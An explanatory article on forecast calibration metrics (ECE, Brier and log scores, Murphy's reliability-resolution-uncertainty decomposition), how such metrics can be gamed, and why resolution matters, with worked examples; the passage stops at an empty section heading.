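# How calibration metrics can be gamed, and why resolution matters as much as reliability

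## What is a calibrated forecast, and how is calibration scored?

A probability forecast gives the probability that an event will happen. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecast probabilities imply. For example, rain falls on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. Weather services were the first to check forecasts this way on a large scale, and machine-learning researchers now apply the same test to the confidence of classifiers and language models.

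A forecast, here, is a number p between 0 and 1. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The base rate is the share of cases in which the event happens, so 45 wet days in 100 make a base rate of 0.45. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, call a forecaster perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that the forecaster uses,

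$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p = v\,] = v.$$

A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, events given a probability v happen a fraction v of the time, for every v the forecaster uses. If a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of 100 independent events, about 80 should happen, but 76 or 84 would not be surprising, since the standard deviation of the count is 4.

Calibration matters because it lets people take a forecast at face value. Gopalan and Hu give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose the inconvenience of carrying one on a dry day counts as a loss of 0.1, and going without one on a wet day counts as a loss of 0.9. Carrying the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is 10% or more then minimizes the expected loss. A person who has only a calibrated forecast to go on can apply that rule to the stated probability without correcting it first.

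Two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 60% and 30%. Each number describes how often it rains across all the days on which that forecaster gives that number, and the two forecasters group the days differently.

The definition also applies to a machine that answers questions. The event becomes "the answer is right", the forecast becomes the machine's confidence, and the base rate becomes its overall accuracy. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) ran this check on two image classifiers, a five-layer network of an older design and a newer 110-layer one. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

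*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists three places to look for a language model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, the confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another, so a claim about its calibration means little unless we know which signal was measured. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Developers seldom publish such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families.

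### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. The horizontal axis shows the forecast probability, and the vertical axis shows how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that probability. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the stated probabilities were too high, which for a classifier is overconfidence, and points above it mean they were too low.

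In an early example of such figures, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau sorted 85 rain forecasts into five probability ranges and counted how often it rained in each (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950).

| Forecast probability of rain | Observed frequency of rain |
|---|---|
| 0.00–0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.20–0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.60–0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 0.50 |

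In a reliability diagram, these points would fall below the diagonal. In each of the upper four ranges, rain was rarer than even the lowest forecast in the range, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. But the points also rise from left to right, because higher forecasts went with more rain. The forecaster could therefore tell wetter days from drier ones, at least roughly. If the line had been flat, rain would have been equally common whatever the forecast. The slope and the distance from the diagonal are separate pieces of information, so a reader needs to check both.

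The points alone do not show whether each is based on three forecasts or three thousand. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists under the World Meteorological Organization, therefore describes the diagram with a histogram of the forecasts beside it. A forecaster who gives the base rate every day has only one point in the diagram, exactly on the diagonal.

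### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average distance between the stated probability and the observed frequency:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p\,] - p\,\bigr|.$$

If a forecaster uses only a few distinct values, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the sum of the gaps at each value, each weighted by the share of forecasts at that value. *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics*, a University of Washington course note, uses this form. Suppose that over 100 days a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 50 days, 35 of which turn out wet, and a 20% chance on the other 50, 10 of which turn out wet. The gap is 0.10 at 80% and zero at 20%, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, an average gap of five percentage points.

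A neural network rarely produces the same confidence twice. If exactly one case has confidence 0.8137, the observed frequency at that value is either 0 or 1, and the comparison is meaningless. Researchers therefore group nearby forecasts into bins. With n forecasts in M bins, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m\,\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of forecasts in bin m, $\bar{y}_m$ is the observed frequency of the event in that bin and $\bar{p}_m$ is the average forecast there. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, and most later work on neural networks reports some version of this estimate, although its value can change with the choice of bins.

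### The Brier score, the log score and proper scoring rules

ECE compares groups of forecasts with groups of outcomes. The older scores take forecasts one at a time. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. For yes-or-no events it runs from 0 to 1. Brier's own version added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every value, so his scale ran from 0 to 2. He worked through ten real forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. They scored 0.19 on his scale, or 0.095 on the modern one. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the modern scale. The ten forecasts therefore did much better than a forecaster who knew the base rate and nothing else.

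The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Machine-learning researchers usually flip the sign, so that lower is better, and call the result negative log likelihood or cross-entropy. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. When an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the squared error is 0.98 and the log loss (with natural logarithms) is about 4.6. If the forecast was 0.01%, the squared error is only slightly higher, but the log loss doubles to 9.2, and if the forecast was zero, the log loss is infinite.

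The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper scoring rules. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe, and strictly proper if stating anything else gives a worse expected score. They trace the term to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy.

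Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. One such rule scores a forecast by the probability it gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes that rain has a 70% chance and states a probability p expects a score of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which equals 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest when p is 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a version of this rule, the linear score, and note that it is not proper despite its intuitive appeal.

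Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts, only one of which concerns calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can therefore still have a high Brier score if the weather is hard to predict. Writers on language models do not always distinguish the Brier score from calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores the stated confidence of 15 models with the Brier score and reports that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. The Brier score also depends on accuracy and on how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, so a ranking by Brier score could differ from a ranking by ECE.

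### Four ways to game a calibration metric

Brier was already worried about gaming. He wrote that forecasters often find it easier to work out how a forecast will affect their score than to work out the weather, which leads to "hedging" or "playing the system". Broadly, gaming is any improvement in a score that does not come from better forecasts. This covers four situations, which differ in who is gaming the score and what they know, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

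A forecaster with no information about individual questions can get a good calibration score, even without meaning to game it, by giving the base rate every time. A language model can do this by attaching the same confidence to every answer. If it is right on 70% of questions and always reports 70% confidence, its ECE is zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models (2026)* points out that such a model nonetheless gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

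People can exploit a metric without meaning to, by training a model to minimize it or by trying many models and keeping the one with the lowest value. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with histogram binning, a correction method that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on earlier data. The method adjusts nearly the same quantity that ECE measures. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it cut ECE from 0.024 to 0.007, but it cut the calibration error computed separately for each class of image only from 0.030 to 0.021. Some of the improvement was real, but it looked far larger under ECE than under the stricter per-class measure.

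An informed forecaster may misreport on purpose. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) describes a doctor who estimates the chance that a tumour is malignant. If the doctor is scored by calibration error on a sample of patients, reporting something other than the real estimate may make the doctor look better calibrated. Unlike the forecaster who knows only the base rate, this doctor has useful knowledge and withholds it to get a better score. Hartline and colleagues found that every calibration measure known before theirs gave forecasters some incentive to misreport.

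In the last kind of gaming, an evaluator computes several versions of the metric on the same forecasts, varying the number of bins, their edges or the type of average, and publishes the most flattering one. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) warn in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* that the choice of bins lets an analyst "fudge results", on purpose or by accident, and they see this as a particular problem where regulators want one standard for compliance. Nixon and colleagues found that the ranking of correction methods also changed drastically with the calibration measure.

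### Two forecasters with zero calibration error

The earlier forecaster said 80% on 50 days and 20% on the other 50, and it rained on 70% of the days with an 80% forecast. If the forecaster had said 70% on those days instead, the ECE would have been zero. A second forecaster who said 45% on each of the same 100 days would also have an ECE of zero, because it rained on 45 of them.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
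|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% | 0.05 | 0.190 | 0.570 |
| 70% or 20% | 0 | 0.185 | 0.556 |
| 45% every day | 0 | 0.248 | 0.688 |

An organizer who moves a daily outdoor event indoors whenever rain is more likely than not would make the wrong choice on 25 of the 100 days using the 70%-or-20% forecasts. Using the forecasts that are always 45%, the organizer would never move the event indoors, and rain would spoil it on 45 days. Both forecasters have a perfect ECE. The forecaster who said 80% or 20% has a worse ECE than the one who always says 45%, even though the 80%-or-20% forecasts would lead to the same 25 mistakes as the 70%-or-20% forecasts.

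*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains half the time. The first says 50% every day. The second says 0% or 100% on 99 days out of 100 and is always right on those days. On the remaining days, the second forecaster says 49% when the true rate is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. The paper shows that nobody, whatever decision they face, can expect to do worse by following the second forecaster than by following the first, and many people would do far better. Yet the first forecaster has the better ECE, at zero compared with 0.0002 for the second.

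## How does the Brier score split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty?

The Brier score puts Feng and colleagues' two forecasters in the opposite order from ECE. The forecaster who says 50% every day scores 0.25, and the one who is certain and right on 99 days out of 100 scores about 0.0025. The order changes because the Brier score depends on more than calibration. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split it into three terms:

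$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability term} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty term}.$$

The reliability term is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event happened when the forecaster stated it, so it is zero for a calibrated forecaster. Resolution is high when the event happens much more often after some forecasts than after others. It is subtracted from the other two terms because a lower Brier score is better. The uncertainty term is the variance of the outcomes, which is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

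### Three forecasters and 1,000 questions

Suppose three forecasters give probabilities for the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The answer to 600 of them is yes, so the base rate is 0.6.

- Forecaster A says 0.9 on 500 questions, 450 of which turn out to be yes, and 0.3 on the other 500, 150 of which turn out to be yes.
- Forecaster B says 0.6 on every question.
- Forecaster C sorts the questions into the same two groups as A, but says 1.0 on the first group and 0.2 on the second.

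A and B are perfectly calibrated. C's forecasts are too extreme in both directions, because events forecast at 100% happen only 90% of the time and events forecast at 20% happen 30% of the time.

We can calculate A's Brier score directly from the squared errors. In the first group, the squared error is 0.01 on each of the 450 yes answers and 0.81 on each of the 50 no answers, for a total of 45. In the second group, it is 0.49 on each of 150 questions and 0.09 on each of the other 350, for a total of 105. Dividing the combined total of 150 by the 1,000 questions gives a score of 0.15. The same calculation gives 0.24 for B and 0.16 for C.

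### Deriving the three terms

The derivation needs only a few lines of algebra, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out in full. First, sort the questions by forecast. Let $w_k$ be the share of questions on which the forecaster said $p_k$, and let $q_k$ be the share of those questions on which the event happened. When the event happens the squared error is $(1-p_k)^2$, and when it does not the squared error is $p_k^2$. The average squared error in group k is therefore

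$$(1-q_k)\,p_k^2 + q_k(1-p_k)^2 \;=\; q_k - 2q_kp_k + p_k^2.$$

Completing the square turns this into

$$(p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

The first part is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which would remain even if the forecaster had stated that frequency exactly. In C's first group, the forecast is 1.0 and the frequency is 0.9, so the average squared error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

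Averaging over all the groups gives a two-term form of the Brier score:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{reliability term}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\, q_k(1-q_k)}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

In *External Correspondence*, a review of these methods for psychologists, Yates (1982) credits this form to the meteorologist Frederick Sanders, who published it in 1963. A's refinement is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.15, which is A's whole Brier score. C has the same refinement plus a reliability term of 0.01. B has only one group, so its refinement is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

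Refinement depends partly on how well the forecaster sorts the questions and partly on how variable the answers are to begin with. Murphy's form separates the two. With $\bar{y}$ for the base rate, the variance of all the outcomes is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$. Like any variance, it equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them:

$$\bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) = \sum_k w_k\, q_k(1-q_k) + \sum_k w_k (\bar{y}-q_k)^2.$$

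The last sum is resolution. Refinement is therefore the uncertainty term minus resolution, and substituting this into the two-term form gives Murphy's result:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{reliability term}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (\bar{y}-q_k)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty term}}.$$

The equation is exact when the forecaster uses a limited set of probabilities, although grouping nearby forecasts into bins adds small extra terms. For the three forecasters it gives these values:

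| Forecaster | Reliability term | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

B has the same ECE as A and a better ECE than C. But C has a much better Brier score than B, because miscalibration adds only 0.01 to C's score and resolution subtracts 0.09. ECE and the reliability term measure the same gaps, but ECE averages their absolute size and the reliability term averages their squares. C's gaps of 0.1 therefore give it an ECE of 0.10 and a reliability term of 0.01.

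The names of these terms vary between authors. Sanders called refinement "resolution", so lower values of his resolution are better, while higher values of Murphy's are better. Yates calls the two "Sanders resolution" and "Murphy resolution". *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) calls refinement "sharpness", a word that most statisticians use for something else. It is safest to check the formula before comparing published values.

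### What each term measures

The uncertainty term is the Brier score a forecaster would get by always forecasting the base rate. It is largest, at 0.25, when the event happens half the time, and it falls to zero when the event always or never happens. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare. Yates gives the example of two diagnosticians who see different patients. The first has a Brier score of 0.13 and the second has 0.23, so the first looks better. But only 10% of the first one's patients have the disease, which gives an uncertainty term of 0.09, while 45% of the second one's patients have it, which gives 0.2475. The first diagnostician did worse than someone who gave every patient the base rate, and the second did slightly better.

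In the reliability diagram, the reliability term is the average squared vertical distance of the points from the diagonal. Resolution is their average squared vertical distance from a horizontal line at the base rate. Both averages weight each point by the number of forecasts it represents. B's only point lies where the two lines cross, so both terms are zero.

Resolution can never exceed the uncertainty term. It equals that term when the event always happens or never happens within each group. A's resolution is 0.09 out of a possible 0.24, so A's forecasts account for 37.5% of the variance in the answers. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, compares this ratio to the R² of a regression, which is also the share of variance explained.

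The stated probabilities affect resolution only by determining which questions are grouped together. Yates points out that resolution could be calculated even if the forecasts were not numbers. He imagines a market analyst who says 20% before every price rise and 70% before every fall. This analyst has perfect resolution, and an investor who noticed the pattern could profit from it, but the stated probabilities are badly wrong. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a forecaster says 0 whenever the event happens and 1 whenever it does not. Resolution is then at its maximum, and the reliability term is 1. On the 1,000 questions, this forecaster's Brier score would be 1 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 1, the worst possible.

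### The terms as differences between scores

Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a way to get the same three terms by subtracting one Brier score from another. It uses three sets of forecasts for the same questions: the original forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts and the base rate. To recalibrate, replace each stated probability with the frequency observed when the forecaster stated it. Then

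$$\begin{aligned}
\text{reliability term} &= \mathrm{BS}(\text{original}) - \mathrm{BS}(\text{recalibrated}),\\
\text{resolution} &= \mathrm{BS}(\text{base rate}) - \mathrm{BS}(\text{recalibrated}),\\
\text{uncertainty term} &= \mathrm{BS}(\text{base rate}).
\end{aligned}$$

In the example, recalibrating C changes its forecasts of 1.0 to 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.3, which are A's forecasts. B always forecasts the base rate. C's reliability term is therefore C's Brier score minus A's, 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01, and C's resolution is B's score minus A's, 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09.

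On this reading, the reliability term is the amount by which a forecaster could lower the Brier score by relabelling the same forecasts. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025), a machine-learning paper, similarly describes calibration error as the loss that the best possible post-processing would remove, and refinement error as the loss that remains. The possible improvement may be small even when the forecasts have obvious faults. In a worked example from Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition*, 64 forecasts have a Brier score of 0.199, and events given a 0% chance happened a quarter of the time, more often than events given a 25% chance. Yet the reliability term is only 0.012, so perfect relabelling would still leave a score of about 0.19.

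Relabelling can turn C into A but not B, because B says 0.6 on every question and that number doesn't show which of A's groups a question belongs to. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes the general point that a forecast compresses the evidence behind it, and that recalibration cannot restore information lost in the compression. B would need to look at the questions again. In an experiment that Yates describes, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people feedback on each part of their scores. Calibration generally improved while resolution stayed about the same, which fits this pattern. Yates adds that the participants apparently received little or no explanation of what their resolution scores meant, so the experiment may understate what training can do.

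With real data, the sizes of the reliability and resolution terms depend on how the analyst recalibrates the forecasts. Siegert used forecasts of whether each European summer from 1983 to 2009 would be warmer than the one before. These forecasts had a Brier score of 0.139, and always giving the base rate would have scored 0.241. Replacing the forecasts with observed frequencies in five bins lowered the score to 0.116, which makes reliability about 0.022 and resolution 0.125. Recalibrating with a smooth curve instead lowered the score only to 0.128, which makes reliability about 0.010 and resolution 0.113. Siegert fitted and tested both corrections on the same 27 summers, so the figures illustrate the method but are little guide to how well either correction would work on new summers.

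The base rate can also be the wrong comparison. European summers were getting warmer over those years, so last summer's temperature was a better guide to the next one than the long-run average. Siegert examined forecasts of the temperature itself, using a score that adds up Brier scores over every possible temperature threshold. When he replaced the long-run average with a forecast based on the previous summer as the baseline, resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043 and the reliability term did not change. Anyone who knew the previous summer's temperature could therefore have matched much of the forecasting system's apparent advantage.

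### The same split for the log score and other proper scores

Siegert's subtraction works for any score. For strictly proper scores, Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the reliability and resolution terms are never negative and keep their meanings. He notes that Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg derived a similar result for yes-or-no events in 1982. His own proof also covers events with several possible outcomes, such as rain, hail, snow or sunshine.

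The proof uses two quantities, entropy and divergence. Let $s(p,q)$ be the expected score of a forecaster who says $p$ when the event has probability $q$, with lower scores better. The entropy $e(q) = s(q,q)$ is the expected score of someone who states the right probability. The divergence $d(p,q) = s(p,q) - e(q)$ is the extra expected penalty for saying $p$ instead. If the score is strictly proper, the divergence is zero when $p$ equals $q$ and positive otherwise.

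| Score | Entropy $e(q)$ | Divergence $d(p,q)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | $q(1-q)$ | $(p-q)^2$ |
| Log score | $-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$ | $q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ |

In group k, the average score is $e(q_k) + d(p_k,q_k)$. A forecaster who said $\bar{y}$ in every group would average $\sum_k w_k\,[e(q_k) + d(\bar{y},q_k)]$. But that forecaster is just giving the base rate every time, which scores $e(\bar{y})$ overall. Setting the two equal and solving for the average entropy within the groups gives

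$$\text{average score} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\, d(p_k,q_k)}_{\text{reliability term}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\, d(\bar{y},q_k)}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{e(\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty term}}.$$

With the Brier score's entropy and divergence, this is Murphy's equation. With the log score, the uncertainty term is Shannon entropy, and resolution is the mutual information between forecast and outcome, which is how much learning the forecast reduces uncertainty about the outcome on average. On the 1,000 questions, the uncertainty term is 0.673 and A's resolution is 0.205, so A's log loss is 0.468. In bits, A's forecast removes about 0.30 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about each answer, while B's removes none.

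C's forecasts carry as much information as A's, so C's resolution is also 0.205. But C's log loss is infinite, because C said 1.0 on 50 questions where the answer was no. All of that penalty is in the reliability term. If C had said 0.99, the log loss would have been 0.554, better than B's 0.673. Yates recommends the Brier score over the log score because, under the log score, a single false certainty outweighs all the other forecasts.

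Bröcker shows which comparisons depend on the choice of score. He calls one forecaster sufficient for another if someone using only the first's forecasts and, if necessary, random draws could produce forecasts with the same statistical relation to the outcomes as the second's. A is sufficient for B, because anyone can ignore A's forecast and say 0.6, but B is not sufficient for A. A forecaster who is sufficient for another has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score, so when both are calibrated, the first's total score is at least as good. Miscalibration can change this order, because a poor reliability term can outweigh the extra resolution. For example, C is sufficient for B and beats B on the Brier score, but loses to B on the log score.

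Pohle extended the split further, to forecasts of averages and other single numbers, and applied it to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The survey's forecasts of inflation and economic growth were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one. Pohle found no sign of miscalibration and traced the drop to a lack of resolution. Correcting for systematic errors would have helped little, because the forecasters mainly lacked information about the next quarter.

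### Resolution and sharpness

Sharpness is easy to confuse with resolution. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines sharpness as the concentration of the forecasts and stresses that it is a property of the forecasts only. For yes-or-no events, forecasts near 0 and 1 are sharp whatever the outcomes, but measuring resolution requires knowing the outcomes.

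Sharpness can be measured simply by the variance of the forecasts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* proves that resolution is the variance of the recalibrated forecasts. Recalibration leaves perfectly calibrated forecasts unchanged, so their two variances are equal. A's forecasts lie 0.3 above and below their mean of 0.6, which makes both variances 0.09. C's forecasts lie 0.4 above and below the same mean, so they are sharper, with a variance of 0.16, but they are no more informative than A's, and C's resolution is still 0.09.

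Yates derived another way of splitting the Brier score that shows what the extra sharpness costs. Writing $\bar{p}$ for the average forecast,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \mathrm{Var}(y) + \mathrm{Var}(p) + (\bar{p}-\bar{y})^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(p,y).$$

Spreading the forecasts out raises the second term, their variance, so it improves the Brier score only if the covariance between forecasts and outcomes rises enough to compensate. A's score is 0.24 + 0.09 + 0 − 0.18 = 0.15, and C's is 0.24 + 0.16 + 0 − 0.24 = 0.16. C's score is worse because its variance is 0.07 higher than A's, while the covariance term subtracts only 0.06 more.

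Yates saw a more extreme version of this when he asked 38 people at two Michigan universities to forecast 20 college basketball games. The home team won 13 of them, so giving the home team a 65% chance every time would have scored 0.2275. Only nine people did better. The person with the worst score, 0.369, gave forecasts with a variance of 0.093, and they were slightly higher on average for the home teams that lost than for those that won. A person near the middle of the ranking gave similar forecasts for most games, with a variance of about 0.005, and scored 0.243. Across the group, the forecasts varied about ten times as much as necessary for the little information they carried.

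Sharpness is more useful for comparing forecasters who are already calibrated. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and they used a simulation to show why calibration checks alone are not enough. Each of its 10,000 rounds drew a mean at random and then an outcome around that mean. One forecaster knew the mean in each round, and another knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes. Both gave ranges meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time, and the ranges did so in 90.0% and 90.7% of rounds, respectively. But the first forecaster's ranges averaged 3.29 units wide, compared with 4.65 for the second.

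Pohle notes that this advice applies only to perfectly calibrated forecasts, and argues that in practice forecasters may have to trade some calibration for resolution. He proposes judging forecasts by calibration and resolution instead. This gives the same result as Gneiting and colleagues' rule when the forecasts are calibrated, and it still works when they are not. For example, C would improve by adopting A's numbers, even though this would reduce the variance of C's forecasts from 0.16 to 0.09.

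## Why does resolution matter as much as reliability?

One way to compare reliability and resolution is to work out how much each saves someone who acts on forecasts. Suppose a builder can cover a site against rain at a cost of c, and rain on an uncovered site causes a loss of 1. If the builder takes a forecast probability p of rain at face value, the expected loss from leaving the site uncovered is p, so covering it is worthwhile whenever p is greater than c. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss problem.

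Suppose each of the 1,000 questions in the earlier example is about whether it rains on a given day, and it rains on 60% of the days. A is calibrated and forecasts 0.9 on half the days and 0.3 on the other half. B always forecasts 0.6. C sorts the days as A does but forecasts 1.0 and 0.2. Suppose also that covering a building site for a day costs c = 0.5 and rain on an uncovered site costs 1. A builder who follows A covers the site on the half of the days with the higher forecast, which costs an average of 0.25 a day, and loses another 0.15 a day to rain on the other half, for a total of 0.40. A builder who follows C makes the same choices. A builder who follows B covers the site every day and pays 0.50.

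| Cost of covering the site, c | Average daily cost with A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.275 |
| 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.600 | 0.525 |
| 0.95 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.625 |

When c is 0.25, C's miscalibration leads a builder to leave the site uncovered on the 500 days with a forecast of 0.2. It rains on 30% of those days, so covering the site would have been cheaper. C is then worse than B, who knows only the base rate. The same is true for any c between 0.2 and 0.3 or between 0.9 and 1. Between 0.3 and 0.9, C is better than B because C's forecasts, unlike B's, separate wetter days from drier ones. A does at least as well as both B and C at every value of c.

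### Averaging over many users

Now suppose there are many builders, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone who knew the weather in advance would pay c on wet days and nothing on dry days. We can add up how much more the builders pay when they all follow a forecast of p. If it rains, those with c above p have left their sites uncovered, and each loses 1 instead of c. If it stays dry, those with c below p have each wasted c. The average extra cost is

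$$\int_p^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} \;\text{ if it rains,} \qquad \int_0^p c\,dc = \frac{p^2}{2} \;\text{ if it does not.}$$

Both are half the squared error, so the average extra cost is half the Brier score, or 0.075 a day for A, 0.12 for B and 0.08 for C. Lowering the reliability term by 0.01 saves these builders 0.005 a day on average, and so does raising resolution by 0.01. In this sense, resolution matters as much as reliability. C's miscalibration costs the builders 0.005 a day, while B's lack of resolution costs them 0.045.

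Mark Schervish showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that other proper scores are also averages of this kind, with more weight on some values of c than on others. The log score gives each c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. The log score therefore penalizes false certainty heavily and suits users for whom protection is very cheap or very expensive. The reliability term and resolution still count equally in the total, but the weights change their sizes.

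### When one forecaster is better for everyone

Averaging over users can hide that some users would be better off with a different forecaster. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) set out when one calibrated forecaster is at least as good as another for every user. They call the first forecaster "at least as refined" as the second if adding random noise to the first's forecasts could produce forecasts like the second's.

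For example, suppose a calibrated forecaster says 0.8 on half the days and 0.4 on the other half. Someone with A's forecasts could imitate this forecaster by rolling a die each day. They would say 0.8 when A says 0.9 and 0.4 when A says 0.3, but swap the two if the die showed a six. It would then rain on 5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.8 of the days with a forecast of 0.8 and, by the same calculation, on 0.4 of the other days. Nobody can make better decisions by adding noise to the forecasts, so no user should prefer this forecaster to A.

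In symbols, let $w_A(x)$ be the share of days on which A says x, and define $w_B(y)$ similarly for B. A is at least as refined as B if there are probabilities $h(y \mid x)$ of saying y when A says x such that, for every y,

$$\sum_x h(y\mid x)\,w_A(x) = w_B(y), \qquad \sum_x h(y\mid x)\,x\,w_A(x) = y\,w_B(y).$$

The first equation makes the imitation use each probability as often as B does, and the second keeps the imitation calibrated. A forecaster who always gives the base rate is the least refined, and one who always gives 0 or 1 and is always right is the most refined.

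The idea comes from the statistician David Blackwell, who in the early 1950s asked when one experiment is more informative than another whatever decision depends on the result. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that, for calibrated forecasters, being at least as refined is the same as Blackwell's condition, the sufficiency that Bröcker later used in his proof. They also give a test that needs only the frequencies with which the two forecasters use each probability. It is easiest to understand through the cost-loss problem. With a calibrated forecast p, the builder pays c or p, whichever is less. Compared with covering the site every day, the forecasts therefore save an average of

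$$\sum_{x<c} w(x)\,(c-x).$$

A is at least as refined as B if this saving is at least as large with A as with B for every c. When the forecasters use a fixed list of probabilities, checking the values of c on that list is enough, because the saving is linear between them. If A passes this test, A is also at least as good as B for every other decision that depends on whether it rains, including those with more than two options.

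Many pairs of forecasters fail the test in both directions. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives an example with two calibrated forecasters, D and E, where it rains on half the days. D forecasts a 20% chance of rain on half the days and 80% on the other half. Out of every ten days, E forecasts 50% on six, 0% on two and 100% on two.

| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.15 |
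| Average cost when c = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Average cost when c = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

E is better for builders whose c is below one third or above two thirds, and D is better for those in between. E has the better Brier score, but D has a slightly better spherical score, which is also strictly proper. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* makes the same point about medicine, where the better set of probabilities can depend on how likely a disease must be before doctors treat it. Feng and colleagues note that Blackwell's ordering also does not measure how much better one forecaster is than another.

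### Repairing a forecast

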